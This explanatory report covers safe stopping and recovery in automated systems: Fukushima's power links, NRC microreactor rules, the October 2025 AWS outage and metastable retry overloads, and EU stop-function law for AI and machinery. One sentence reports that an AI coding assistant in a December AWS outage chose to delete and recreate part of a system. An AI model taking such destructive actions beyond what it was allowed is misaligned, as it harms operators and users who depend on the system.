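Radiation then made every repair harder. Staff had to limit their time near the reactor, and the emergency centre briefly ordered people working outdoors to retreat. A common cause had disabled the units, but damage in Unit 1 was now slowing work on the others, as happens in a cascading failure. Portable equipment is therefore most useful if crews can connect it from outside before any fuel is damaged, and if the reactor can release pressure without the main power supply.

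Separating the power supplies would have addressed the shared cause more directly. Unit 6's surviving generator shows that this can work, but only if the whole route to the reactor, including the switchgear, stays dry. TEPCO had installed cable links between neighbouring units about ten years earlier, and staff used one to bring power from Unit 6 to Unit 5 about 16.5 hours after the blackout began. Both units avoided a meltdown. The links joined only pairs of units, so Units 1 to 4 could not use Unit 6's generator.

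More electrical links between units would have let one generator supply more of them, but the links could also spread an electrical fault or overload the only working supply. Placing equipment higher protects it from floods, but not from a fire, a design error or an earthquake that shakes every building. A generator is also of limited use if the pumps it powers are damaged. Unit 6 had electricity throughout, but staff had to repair parts of its cooling systems that the flood had damaged.

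### Small reactors with no operator on site

Some companies want to build microreactors, which typically produce no more than 20 MW of heat, and run them remotely or autonomously. Autonomous operation does not require machine learning, since fixed rules can also start, adjust and stop a reactor. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) listed remote and autonomous operation as a topic for action in a staff working document that it labelled as not an official position (NRC, 2025).

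On 1 May 2026, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission proposed new rules, known as Part 57, in *Licensing Requirements for Microreactors and Other Reactors With Comparable Risk Profiles*. A presidential order set 23 November 2026 as the deadline for the final version. According to POWER Magazine, the proposal would make remote and autonomous operation possible and could let one licensed operator oversee a whole fleet of reactors.

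The proposal addresses loss of cooling mainly through design requirements. National Law Review's *NRC Proposes New Licensing Framework for Microreactors* (2026) reports that an applicant must show that a person at the site boundary would receive no more than 1 rem (10 millisieverts) in an accident. The reactor may contain no more than a combined 10 tonnes of uranium, thorium and plutonium, partly to limit decay heat. The design criteria include shutting the reactor down and removing its heat, through design features where possible.

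A small reactor has much less decay heat to remove. An hour after a year-long run ends, a 20 MW reactor produces about 215 kW by the Way-Wigner formula, compared with 15 MW for Unit 1. Some designs may be able to lose that much heat through their walls. But decay heat depends on the power a reactor has been producing, so the mass of its fuel is only an indirect guide. Two reactors with 10 tonnes of fuel each can differ by a factor of several in the heat they give off after shutdown. The NRC has asked whether a performance-based criterion would be better, and for decay heat it probably would.

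Requirements for handling a lost connection were less settled, since the NRC also asked for public comments on remote and autonomous operation. The simplest rule would require a reactor to shut down if it loses contact with its operator for longer than a set time. If passive cooling can then remove the decay heat indefinitely, the reactor would be much safer than Unit 1 was an hour after the earthquake.

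A shutdown may still not be safe for the people who depend on the reactor. The NRC expects microreactors to serve remote communities, military bases and other places where the grid is unreliable or absent, so a shutdown could cut off a settlement's only large source of electricity. If the communication equipment also runs on that electricity, the shutdown could prolong the loss of contact that caused it. And if one network fault stops a whole fleet, a single operator would have to check and restart the reactors one by one, much as Waymo's cars had to wait for a limited number of remote staff. A rule for lost communications would therefore need to cover the shutdown, backup power for the link and the instruments, and how many reactors one person may restart at a time.

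## The Amazon cloud outage of October 2025 and the difficulty of restarting

Late on 19 October 2025, Pacific time, programs across the internet lost contact with an Amazon Web Services (AWS) database service in northern Virginia because its entry in the internet's address directory had become empty. Many other AWS services depend on it. Engineers restored the address in 2 hours and 37 minutes, but the disruption continued for almost 12 more hours.

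Conventional programs following fixed rules emptied the address and delayed the recovery. A separate, much smaller outage that December did involve an AI coding assistant. Jacobs reported in *Amazon says AWS AI tools were involved in two outages* that the assistant chose to delete and recreate part of a system. Amazon blamed misconfigured access permissions.

### How the address became empty

Computers on the internet find each other by numerical IP addresses. The Domain Name System (DNS) translates names into these addresses. For the database service, DynamoDB, the addresses belong to load balancers, which distribute incoming requests among servers. The load balancers change constantly and DynamoDB has hundreds of thousands of DNS records, so software keeps the records up to date.

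AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes two programs that manage DynamoDB's DNS records. The DNS Planner regularly writes a new plan, which lists the load balancers for each address and their shares of the traffic. The DNS Enactor applies the plan. Three copies of the Enactor run independently, each in a different availability zone, so that updates continue if one zone fails.

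The outage began with a race condition, a fault that appears only when separate processes happen to act in a particular order:

1. One Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the one in force and began to update the addresses, but ran into unusually long delays.
2. The Planner meanwhile produced many newer plans, and a second Enactor quickly applied one of them to every address.
3. The second Enactor started deleting plans that were far out of date. At the same time, the first Enactor reached DynamoDB's main regional address and replaced the new plan with its old one. It had checked the plan's age only once, at the start.
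4. The second Enactor deleted the old plan, which was now in use. This removed every IP address from the regional record.

The next plan should have repaired the record, but none of the Enactors could apply it. Computer Enhance's *DynamoDB, Don't Leave Me Hanging!*, a programmer's commentary based on a later AWS talk, explains why. Before installing a new plan, an Enactor saved a reference to the current one so that it could roll back, and the code failed if the current plan was missing. The commentary argues that the race only exposed this second defect, because deleting the record by hand would also have stopped the Enactors. This is convincing, since without the second defect the race would probably have caused only a brief interruption.

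The three Enactors were in separate places, which protected against the loss of a building, but they ran the same software and all failed in the same way. The redundancy also made the race possible, since a single Enactor would have no other copy to conflict with. Surfing Complexity's *AWS re:Invent talk on their Oct 25 incident* (2025) similarly points out that technology meant to improve reliability contributed to the failure. *AWS re:Invent 2025*, a summary of the talk by Craig Howard of the DynamoDB team, traces the delays to a locking mechanism meant to keep the Enactors from interfering with each other.

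### The cascade after the repair

AWS's EC2 service rents out virtual servers, which run on physical machines. A management system keeps a temporary record, called a lease, for each physical machine and must check the machine every few minutes to keep the lease active. These checks depended on the DynamoDB database, so leases gradually expired while it was unreachable. Virtual servers that were already running kept working, but a physical machine without a lease could not accept new virtual servers.

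When the database returned at 2:25 am, the management system tried to renew the expired leases. There were so many that the attempts timed out before they finished, and each timeout added another attempt to the queue. AWS, which calls this "congestive collapse", had no established procedure for recovering from it. Its engineers tried several remedies before they limited incoming work at 4:14 am and restarted selected computers in the management system, which cleared their queues. By 5:28 am, every machine had a lease again. This second failure lasted about three hours, longer than the first.

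The recovery then overloaded the system that sends each new virtual server its network settings. That system fell behind, so new servers started without working connections. AWS's load balancers use automatic health checks to find broken equipment, and these checks failed on healthy equipment whose settings had not arrived. The results alternated between failing and passing, so the health-check system repeatedly removed equipment from service and put it back. This extra work slowed the health checks, which triggered an automatic switch away from whole availability zones and left some applications without enough capacity.

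| Pacific time | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 October, 11:48 pm | DynamoDB's regional address becomes empty |
| 20 October, 12:38 am | Engineers identify the DNS fault |
| 2:25 am | DNS records restored; lease renewals start to pile up |
| 4:14 am | Engineers limit new work and begin selective restarts |
| 5:28 am | All leases restored |
| 6:21 am | Delays in sending out network settings |
| 9:36 am | Engineers switch off automatic removal of equipment |
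| 10:36 am | Network settings arrive at normal speed |
| 1:50 pm | EC2 back to normal |
| 2:20 pm | End of the main event in AWS's summary |
| 21 October, 4:05 am | Last data-warehouse clusters available again |

Amazon's *AWS service disruptions outage update* gives 3:01 pm as the time all services were back to normal, but some customers of Redshift, AWS's data-warehouse service, waited until the next morning for theirs to recover. Redshift's automation had tried to replace servers whose credentials had expired, but the replacements could not start, which left the warehouses unusable. Redshift customers in every AWS region who used a certain kind of login also had trouble for the first hour and a half, because a defect made the service check their identity in Virginia.

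AWS's customer support site switched to another region as designed, but then locked out legitimate users. Its designers had prepared for the account system to stop responding, but it returned invalid responses instead. A temperature sensor that gives plausible but wrong readings poses a similar problem.

### Why an overload can outlast its cause

*Metastable failures in distributed systems* (Bronson et al., 2021) introduced a framework for metastable failures, in which a trigger overloads a system and a feedback loop keeps it overloaded after the trigger has gone. Brooker (2021), an engineer at Amazon, welcomed the paper but thought it overstated its novelty, since control engineers and operations researchers already knew about such problems. The collapse of the lease system fits the definition well, since it continued for three hours after the database returned. The empty DNS record was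 not a metastable failure, because the original fault was still present.

The feedback often comes from retries, which are repeated attempts at a failed request. Suppose a service can handle 100 requests a second and normally receives 80. A program that gets no answer within two seconds tries again, up to twice. If the service stops, every attempt fails, and after four seconds the service is receiving 80 new requests, 80 first retries and 80 second retries each second, or 240 in total.

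If these requests queue up, 1,920 are waiting after a ten-second interruption. The service then resumes, fully working, and handles them in order, but clearing the queue takes 19 seconds and the senders stop waiting after two. Every answer arrives too late, and the sender retries again. Demand stays at 240 requests a second and the queue keeps growing, so the service runs at full capacity without completing anything useful. In the earlier example of Waymo's overloaded remote staff, the queue stayed limited because a waiting car sent no new requests.

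The service in this example gets stuck because it uses its capacity on requests nobody is waiting for. If it could reject the excess without using any capacity and answer 100 of the 240 in time, it would soon recover, because only 80 new requests arrive each second.

Huang, Magnusson and colleagues (2022), in *Metastable Failures in the Wild*, give a formula for the load below which a service always recovers once the trigger is gone:

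stable load = C/(w_L × w_C).

C is the normal capacity, w_L is the largest factor by which feedback can multiply the load, and w_C is the largest factor by which feedback can divide the capacity. In the example, retries can triple the load but do not reduce capacity, so the stable load is 100/3, or about 33 new requests a second. At 80 new requests a second, the service runs well until a long enough interruption.

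| Retry rule | Highest demand with 80 new requests a second | Stable load |
|---|---|---|
| No retries | 80 | 100 |
| Retries limited to 10% of new requests | 88 | 91 |
| One retry per request | 160 | 50 |
| Two retries per request | 240 | 33 |
| Unlimited retries | No upper limit | None |

In the example, staying below the stable load would leave two-thirds of the capacity idle, so operators usually accept some risk. Huang and colleagues describe a database that can handle 300 requests a second. A cache, which is a fast store of recent answers, handles 90% of requests, so the service can accept 3,000 a second. If the cache fails, all 3,000 go to the database.

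Huang and colleagues searched hundreds of public incident reports and found 21 likely metastable failures, then added one at Twitter. Retries sustained more than half of the public cases. At least 4 of 15 major AWS outages over a decade were metastable failures. The reports often lacked detail, so the classification is partly judgement.

### Limiting and delaying retries

Retries are useful when a fault is brief or affects only a few requests. AWS's *Timeouts, retries, and backoff with jitter* calls them "selfish" because each one uses more of the server's time to improve one sender's chance of success. Retries also multiply when one service calls another. If a request passes through five layers and each tries three times, a failing database at the bottom can receive 243 times its normal load. AWS therefore generally recommends retrying at only one layer.

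A service like the one in the example can still have a metastable failure when each request has a fixed maximum number of retries. A shared budget is safer because it limits retries across many requests. The client software that customers use to call AWS services has a budget of tokens. Each retry uses some, and the software stops retrying when they run out. AWS scheduled a stricter version to become the default in November 2026. In that version, a retry after a temporary error takes 14 tokens instead of 5, so a full budget of 500 covers 35 such retries instead of 100. For DynamoDB, it also sets a default of four attempts per request, down from as many as ten in some versions.

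The older AWS article says the client software had included such a budget since 2016. But according to the later announcement, the software's default mode in several programming languages, including Python and Java, had no standardised budget. Many customers may therefore have had less protection than they assumed. The drawback of a budget is that users see errors sooner, including some that another attempt would have avoided.

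Senders can also wait longer after each failure, for example one second, then two, then four, which is called exponential backoff. Senders that failed at the same moment would still retry at the same moment, so AWS adds jitter, a random change to each delay. Neither measure reduces the number of retries, so the 80 failing requests a second in the example would still produce 160 retries a second, only later. Backoff and jitter therefore work best when the fault ends before the retries arrive.

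*Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues, 2026) simulates a server that can handle 35 requests per time step and normally receives 30. If senders retry every four steps, a large enough surge traps the server in overload. Exponential backoff, which lengthens the delay after each failed attempt, prevents this. Growing delays help more here than in the example above. The simulation accepts late answers, whereas in that example they are worthless, which probably explains much of the difference.

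Farahbakhsh and colleagues prefer to put original requests ahead of retries, in a separate queue. This would also work in the example, because the 80 new requests a second fit within the capacity of 100. The service would answer them in time, so they would cause no further retries. The method requires senders to label their retries honestly, and it helps less when the backlog consists of necessary work, such as re-establishing thousands of expired leases.

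### Shedding load and restarting in stages

Once a system is stuck, engineers usually have to reduce its load. Huang and colleagues found direct load shedding in over 55% of their cases. Demand has to fall below its normal level before the system can recover. In the example, the queue would begin to shrink only when new requests fell from 80 a second to below 33, so the service would have to turn away about 60% of its users for a time.

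Farahbakhsh and colleagues argue that load shedding treats a symptom, and that the real problem is the order in which the system does its work. That is a good argument for designing systems differently. During an outage, engineers can rarely redesign a queue, but they can choose what to drop. For AWS Lambda, a service that runs small programs on demand, AWS held back background jobs and prioritized requests that someone was waiting for.

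Deleting the queued requests is quicker than working through them, but it would not be enough in the example. Their senders would try again, so 240 requests a second would keep arriving for the next two seconds. Within about a second and a half, the queue would again be too long for anyone to get an answer in time. AWS's engineers both limited new work and restarted computers to clear the queues.

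Restarting in batches can also prevent a second collapse. AWS has not published the real figures, but suppose a management system has 10,000 expired leases and can renew 20 a second, and each attempt times out after 300 seconds. If the system works on all the leases at once and divides its capacity equally, each renewal needs 500 seconds, so they all time out and the system has to start again. In two batches of 5,000, each batch takes 250 seconds and every lease is renewed after 500 seconds.

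AWS took almost two and a half hours to remove its limits on EC2 requests, for much the same reason that data centres should return to a power grid in stages. During that time, customers received errors even though the equipment could have served some of them. AWS also planned to tie its limits on sending out network settings to the length of the queue.

### Switching automation off by hand

AWS engineers noticed the faulty health checks at 6:52 am but did not switch off the automatic removal of equipment until 9:36 am. All healthy equipment could then return to service, and the connection errors stopped. The engineers left automatic removal off until 2:09 pm, so for four and a half hours they would have had to respond manually if a zone had really failed.

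The automation had treated each failed check as an equipment fault. This is reasonable when one machine fails, but when many fail together, the fault is more likely to be in the checks or in something they all depend on. AWS planned to limit how much capacity one load balancer can remove in response to failed checks. The limit would still protect against small failures, but it would leave some broken equipment in use when a zone really fails.

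AWS also disabled the DNS Planner and Enactor worldwide until it had fixed the race condition and added protection against incorrect plans. Howard's team checked the fix with formal modelling, which can explore orders of events that ordinary tests might never produce. The Pragmatic Engineer's *How AWS deals with a major outage* reported that AWS planned to use such methods more widely.

Any long loss of DynamoDB could have caused the lease backlog, so a proof that the Enactors cannot collide would not have prevented it. AWS was therefore also building new tests of the lease recovery process. AWS's *REL05-BP03 Control and limit retry calls*, part of its design advice to customers, warns that backlogs can produce metastable failures. Five months before the outage, *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) had proposed predicting where a service is vulnerable by combining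 queueing theory with simulations and simplified working copies of the service. A recovery process needs this kind of testing at full scale, since it may work for a hundred machines but collapse when every machine needs it at once.

### Beds, doorbells and AI services

Amazon's Ring doorbell cameras and Alexa speakers also had problems during the outage, according to OPB's *Amazon cloud computing outage disrupts Snapchat, Ring and many other online services* (2025), an Associated Press report. Amazon warehouse workers and delivery drivers wrote on Reddit that their internal systems were down, according to Reporter.gr's *Παγκόσμια αναστάτωση από βλάβη στην AWS*, which relays a CNBC report.

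Jacobs names OpenAI's ChatGPT among the applications the outage disrupted. He does not explain which part of ChatGPT depended on the region, so it is unclear whether the AI models stopped or users could not reach them.

The clearest physical effects were on heated, adjustable beds made by Eight Sleep. 404 Media's *The AWS Outage Bricked People's $2,700 Smartbeds* reported that some stayed at full heat and others got stuck in a sitting position. WDEF's *Amazon Web Services Outage Causes Smart Beds To Overheat And Malfunction* reported that the chief executive apologised and the company restored the beds' functions. According to AI Incident Database's *Incident 1243*, the beds reportedly use a deep-learning program in the cloud to control their temperature, and kept their previous settings when they lost their connection to it. Nothing suggests that the program itself made a mistake.

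Keeping the last setting is a poor safe state for a heater, because a temperature that suits someone going to bed may be too warm hours later. A timer in the bed could switch off the heating after a few minutes without contact with the cloud, and buttons on the frame could control the motors without it. One woman had to unplug her bed. Unplugging it stops the heating, but a motorised bed without power cannot lower someone stuck sitting up.

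## What European law requires of a stop function

Two European Union laws set safe-stop requirements for manufacturers. The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, covers AI systems and sets its strictest technical requirements for those it classes as high-risk. The Machinery Regulation, Regulation (EU) 2023/1230, covers machines with moving parts, whether a neural network, a simple program or a relay controls them. Road vehicles such as robotaxis fall outside the Machinery Regulation, and only a few articles of the AI Act apply to them directly.

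### The AI Act's stop button and backup plans

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Under Article 14(4)(e), the overseer must be able to intervene or to interrupt the system with a stop button or a similar procedure that lets it "come to a halt in a safe state". Article 14(4) also requires that overseers can watch for anomalies, override the system's output and stay aware of the tendency to trust automation too much. These duties apply "as appropriate and proportionate", so the Act does not require the same stop button on every system.

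Article 15 requires a high-risk system to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, both within the system and in its environment. Losing power or a network connection would count as a fault in the environment. The article allows developers to achieve this resilience through redundancy, which may include backup or fail-safe plans. A developer who achieves it in another way therefore needs no backup, and the article does not specify how long a backup must last.

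For infrastructure, the two articles work best together. If an AI system sets the pump speeds in a town's water network, a stop button that only cut the power would halt the system but could leave the town without water. In a safe state, the AI sends no more commands and a fallback controller maintains the pressure. Article 14 lets the operator stop the AI, and a backup plan under Article 15 provides the fallback controller.

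### Which infrastructure counts, and from when

Annex III of the AI Act lists the uses that make a system high-risk. For infrastructure, it covers AI systems intended as safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Examples in the Act's preamble include systems that monitor water pressure and systems that control fire alarms in cloud computing centres.

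The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, clarified what counts as a safety component. A component qualifies if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. AI used only to optimise performance does not qualify unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

The European Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 apply the failure test to software that optimises combustion in a household gas appliance, according to Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems*. The software is a safety component even if its maker presents it as an energy saver, because a failure could produce carbon monoxide. A learned cooling controller like Google's would probably not be a safety component if its failure could only shut down servers. The answer is less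 clear if a failure could damage the servers, because the new definition mentions property but the exception for optimisation software mentions only health and safety.

The amending law also postponed the duties for high-risk systems, including Articles 14 and 15. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the systems in Annex III, 16 months later than planned, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws. Systems in service before these dates are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A private water company could therefore install an AI system in November 2027 and run it for years without the stop function that Article 14 requires.

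### Emergency stops, lost connections and remote supervision

The Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027. There is no period in which manufacturers can choose between the old and new rules, according to *Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, a page by the German testing company TÜV NORD. Machines placed on the market before that date follow the 2006 directive, and many will stay in use.

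Under the new rules, a machine needs at least one emergency stop that people can see and reach quickly. It must stop the dangerous process as fast as possible without creating additional risks, and it must work in every operating mode. Releasing the button may permit a restart but must not cause one. A machine is exempt if an emergency stop would not reduce the risk, for example because it would not shorten the stopping time. The emergency stop is a backup to other protection and cannot replace it.

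Under a separate requirement, the loss, return or fluctuation of the power supply or network connection must not lead to a hazardous situation. The machine must not start unexpectedly or drop what it is holding, and it must still carry out a stop command it has already received. Its protective devices must either keep working or stop the machine. Manufacturers can therefore choose either a fail-safe or a fail-operational design.

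The European Union also introduced rules for autonomous mobile machinery, which moves and works without an operator's constant involvement. Where relevant, such a machine must have a supervisory function that sends information to a remote supervisor. The supervisor may use this function only to start the machine, stop it, or move it to a safe position and a safe state. These commands may work only while the supervisor can see the machine's movement and working area, directly or by camera, and the machine's protective devices are operational. The machine must be unable to operate when the supervisory function is inactive.

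### How the 2026 amendments divide machinery

Before July 2026, a truck that used AI to detect pedestrians could fall under both the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation. The amending law moved the Machinery Regulation to Section B of Annex I, the part of the AI Act's product list where Articles 14 and 15 do not apply directly. The Commission must instead write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), an article by the French occupational risk organisation EUROGIP, says that a manufacturer should no longer need separate assessments for the AI component and the whole machine.

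The European Trade Union Confederation objects that this leaves workers' protection uncertain. In Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, it argues that nobody yet knows how completely the Commission will transfer the safeguards. Its example is a forklift that doesn't brake because its AI fails to recognise a worker, and that keeps no record that could explain the failure.

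The delay is no longer than for other products with their own safety laws, whose AI duties also begin in August 2028. The Machinery Regulation already has some rules for machine learning. A machine with "self-evolving behaviour" must not act outside its defined task and movement space, and safety functions that use machine learning need a special conformity assessment. But it is unclear from the wording whether these rules cover a neural network that stops learning before it is sold.

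The complaint about records is stronger. The regulation requires software-based safety systems in such machines to record data on their safety decisions, and the data must be kept for a year. But the data are only for proving conformity when a national authority asks for them. The forklift driver or a safety representative would have no right to them under this provision.

### A warehouse that loses its wireless network

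Suppose a warehouse buys 40 driverless forklift trucks in February 2027 and runs them in aisles where people work. A central server assigns jobs over a wireless network, and one supervisor monitors the trucks from an office. Each truck uses a neural network to recognise people and fixed rules to brake. Then a network switch fails, and all 40 trucks lose their connection.

Each truck must remain safe without the server. The European Union requires the control system of an autonomous machine to perform its safety functions by itself, even when a remote supervisor gives orders. Because these trucks work outside fenced zones, they must also have devices that detect people and obstacles. A truck with a raised pallet must keep holding it.

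Trucks that lose their network connection must probably also stop operating, because the supervisor can then neither receive alerts nor send commands, and the supervisory function is hardly "active". The regulation does not specify how soon a truck must stop, or whether it may first drive to a parking place. For remote-controlled machines, it requires an automatic stop if no validation signal arrives "within a specified time", but the manufacturer chooses the time.

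That choice involves a trade-off. A truck travelling at speed v that waits for t seconds and then brakes at a constant rate a covers a distance of

d = vt + v²/(2a).

A truck moving at 2 metres per second and braking at 1 metre per second squared travels 4 metres if it waits one second before braking, and 22 metres if it waits ten. If its own sensors still detect people, the longer distance adds little danger and may be enough to clear a junction. Short limits also cause many unnecessary stops. If each truck has 12 interruptions longer than one second per shift, but only one longer than ten seconds every ten shifts, a fleet of 40 trucks makes 480 stops per shift with a one-second limit and 4 with a ten-second limit.

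The people who can stop a truck change when the network fails:

| Means of stopping a truck | After the network fails | What the Machinery Regulation requires |
|---|---|---|
| The truck's own sensors and brakes | Still work | Detection of people and obstacles, unless the truck works in a protected enclosure |
| The supervisor's remote command | Does not work | A supervisory function where relevant, without which the truck may not operate |
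| An emergency-stop button on the truck | Still works if it is wired directly | A button for dangerous functions such as lifting, but not for travelling |

The general section on stopping, including emergency stops, does not apply to a mobile machine's travelling function (last row). Travel has its own rules on braking, but the duty to provide a main stopping device and an emergency one refers to a driver, and an autonomous truck has none. Manufacturers usually fit stop buttons to such trucks anyway, so that anyone in the aisle can stop one.

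The regulation covers the combined effect of 40 stopped trucks only indirectly. Machines that work towards the same end and are arranged and controlled to function as a whole legally form a single machine, and the manufacturer's risk assessment must then cover how they affect each other. A fleet under one server may well qualify, but trucks from three suppliers with separate software probably would not. A warehouse operator that combines such trucks under its own control system could become the manufacturer of the combined machine.

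When machines are designed to work together, their stop controls must also be able to stop related equipment whose continued operation may be dangerous. For example, a conveyor that keeps delivering pallets to a stopped truck could push them off the end. But the regulation does not limit how many trucks may stop together or how long they may stay stopped, and it does not require them to leave a route clear. A truck blocking a fire exit counts as a hazard only if the manufacturer foresees it or an inspector notices it.

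Restarting is also largely up to the manufacturer. In automatic mode, trucks may resume without human intervention if this creates no hazard. Restarting all 40 trucks takes 20 minutes if the supervisor has to check each one by camera for 30 seconds, and two hours if one worker has to walk to each truck and spends three minutes on it. Automatic restart is faster, but the server must have the correct position of every truck, including any that staff pushed aside during the outage.

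### Why a stop should act independently of the controller

People usually need a stop function because the controller is doing something wrong. If the stop command passes through the same software, the fault that makes the command necessary may also block it. A frozen program does not read the command, and a learned controller that treats "stop" as one input among many may respond incorrectly in situations its training did not cover. A software update can also change the control and stop functions at once.

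In an independent design, the button or sensor acts on a separate safety circuit, which can brake the truck and cut power to its motor without relying on the main computer. A loaded truck needs a category 1 stop, with stored energy to power the controlled braking, because an abrupt stop could throw the load.

A remote stop command cannot arrive over a broken network, so the safety circuit can instead use a timer like the command-loss timer on a spacecraft. The timer stops the truck if a regular signal from the supervisor does not arrive in time. The supervisor can then stop a truck by withholding the signal, even if the network is down, but any network fault that outlasts the timer also stops the whole fleet.

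Neither law states this principle in general terms. The AI Act's "similar procedure" could be a command to the same software. The Machinery Regulation comes closer, requiring a "fully independent" control for the emergency brake of a driver-operated machine where safety requires it. For other machines, it requires that faults in the control system do not lead to hazardous situations and that nothing prevents a machine from stopping after a stop command. These requirements are difficult to meet with a stop that depends entirely on the main controller.

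The two channels cannot be completely independent, since both rely on the same wheels and floor. A separate circuit also has less information about the truck's surroundings and may stop it on a ramp or in front of a fire door. It therefore makes sense for the main controller to choose a good stopping place while it works properly, and for the independent circuit to stop the truck wherever it is if the controller fails.

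### Late reactions, undefined safe states and whole fleets

A stop button helps only if someone notices the problem in time. If the warehouse supervisor looks at 40 camera feeds for three seconds each, a full round takes two minutes. When a truck develops a fault at a random moment, it takes nearly a minute on average for the supervisor to look at it again. At 2 metres per second, the truck can travel more than 100 metres in that time.

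The Machinery Regulation partly addresses this objection by requiring the machine to alert the supervisor to dangerous situations. But a truck that fails to recognise a person will not alert the supervisor either. A simpler second sensor, such as a laser scanner that stops the truck when anything enters a fixed zone, would protect against this error. Human oversight is better suited to problems that develop over minutes, such as a growing queue of stopped trucks.

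Both laws also use the term "safe state" without defining it, so the manufacturer largely decides what it means. A manufacturer can therefore choose the state that is cheapest to build, such as stopping the truck wherever it is. A single legal definition would work badly, though, because a press should stand still while a water pump should keep running. The Machinery Regulation even excludes equipment for nuclear installations if compliance could undermine nuclear safety. It would be better to require manufacturers to specify the safe state for each kind of failure, how long the machine can remain in it, and which assumptions about other machines it depends on.

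Authorities can also intervene after a machine is sold. If it meets all the requirements but still presents a risk, a member state must require the company responsible to correct, withdraw or recall it. Regulators can therefore act on a stopping strategy that proves dangerous in use, but usually only after an incident reveals the problem.

The hardest objection to answer is that the rules mainly cover single products, so forty trucks can each comply and still block a building together. EU workplace law partly addresses this by requiring employers to keep emergency routes clear, and member states may add rules on how workers use machines. An employer knows the building's layout, which the manufacturer of a single truck may never see, but cannot change how the trucks respond to a lost network unless the manufacturer provides a setting for it. California's power to order driverless fleets out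 of an area and PJM's ride-through proposal for data centres show that rules for groups are feasible.

### Standards still in preparation

Harmonised standards could fill in many of these details, including time limits, stopping places and tests for a whole fleet. They are voluntary, but a product that follows one is presumed to meet the legal requirements that the standard covers. In August 2026, EUROGIP reported that no harmonised standards on AI were available under the Machinery Regulation. Until they are, manufacturers may rely on standards written for the AI Act, but the amending law gives their late preparation as a reason for postponing the high-risk duties.

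Another standard, prEN 50742, will cover the protection of safety software and data against accidental or deliberate changes, which matters for any stop function that uses software. According to IBF Solutions, a machine-safety company, industry representatives asked for the related requirements to start in December 2027 instead of January 2027 because the standard was delayed. The July amendments kept the January date, so manufacturers have to justify their own solutions until the standard is finished.

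Trade unions object that standards can explain how to meet a legal requirement but cannot create one. For example, a standard for driverless trucks could describe a staged restart, but a manufacturer could ignore it unless a legal requirement made a staged restart necessary. The Commission's additions to the Machinery Regulation are therefore the better place for a duty to assess what happens when a whole fleet stops.

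Standards also take a long time to write. Eunews' *Technical standards for businesses* (2026) reports that the Commission wants to cut the average time for drawing up and complying with a European standard from six years to four. The European Parliament and the member states must still approve the plan. Even at the faster pace, if work on a standard for fleet stops began in late 2026, it would not be ready until about 2030, two years after the AI requirements for machinery are due to apply.
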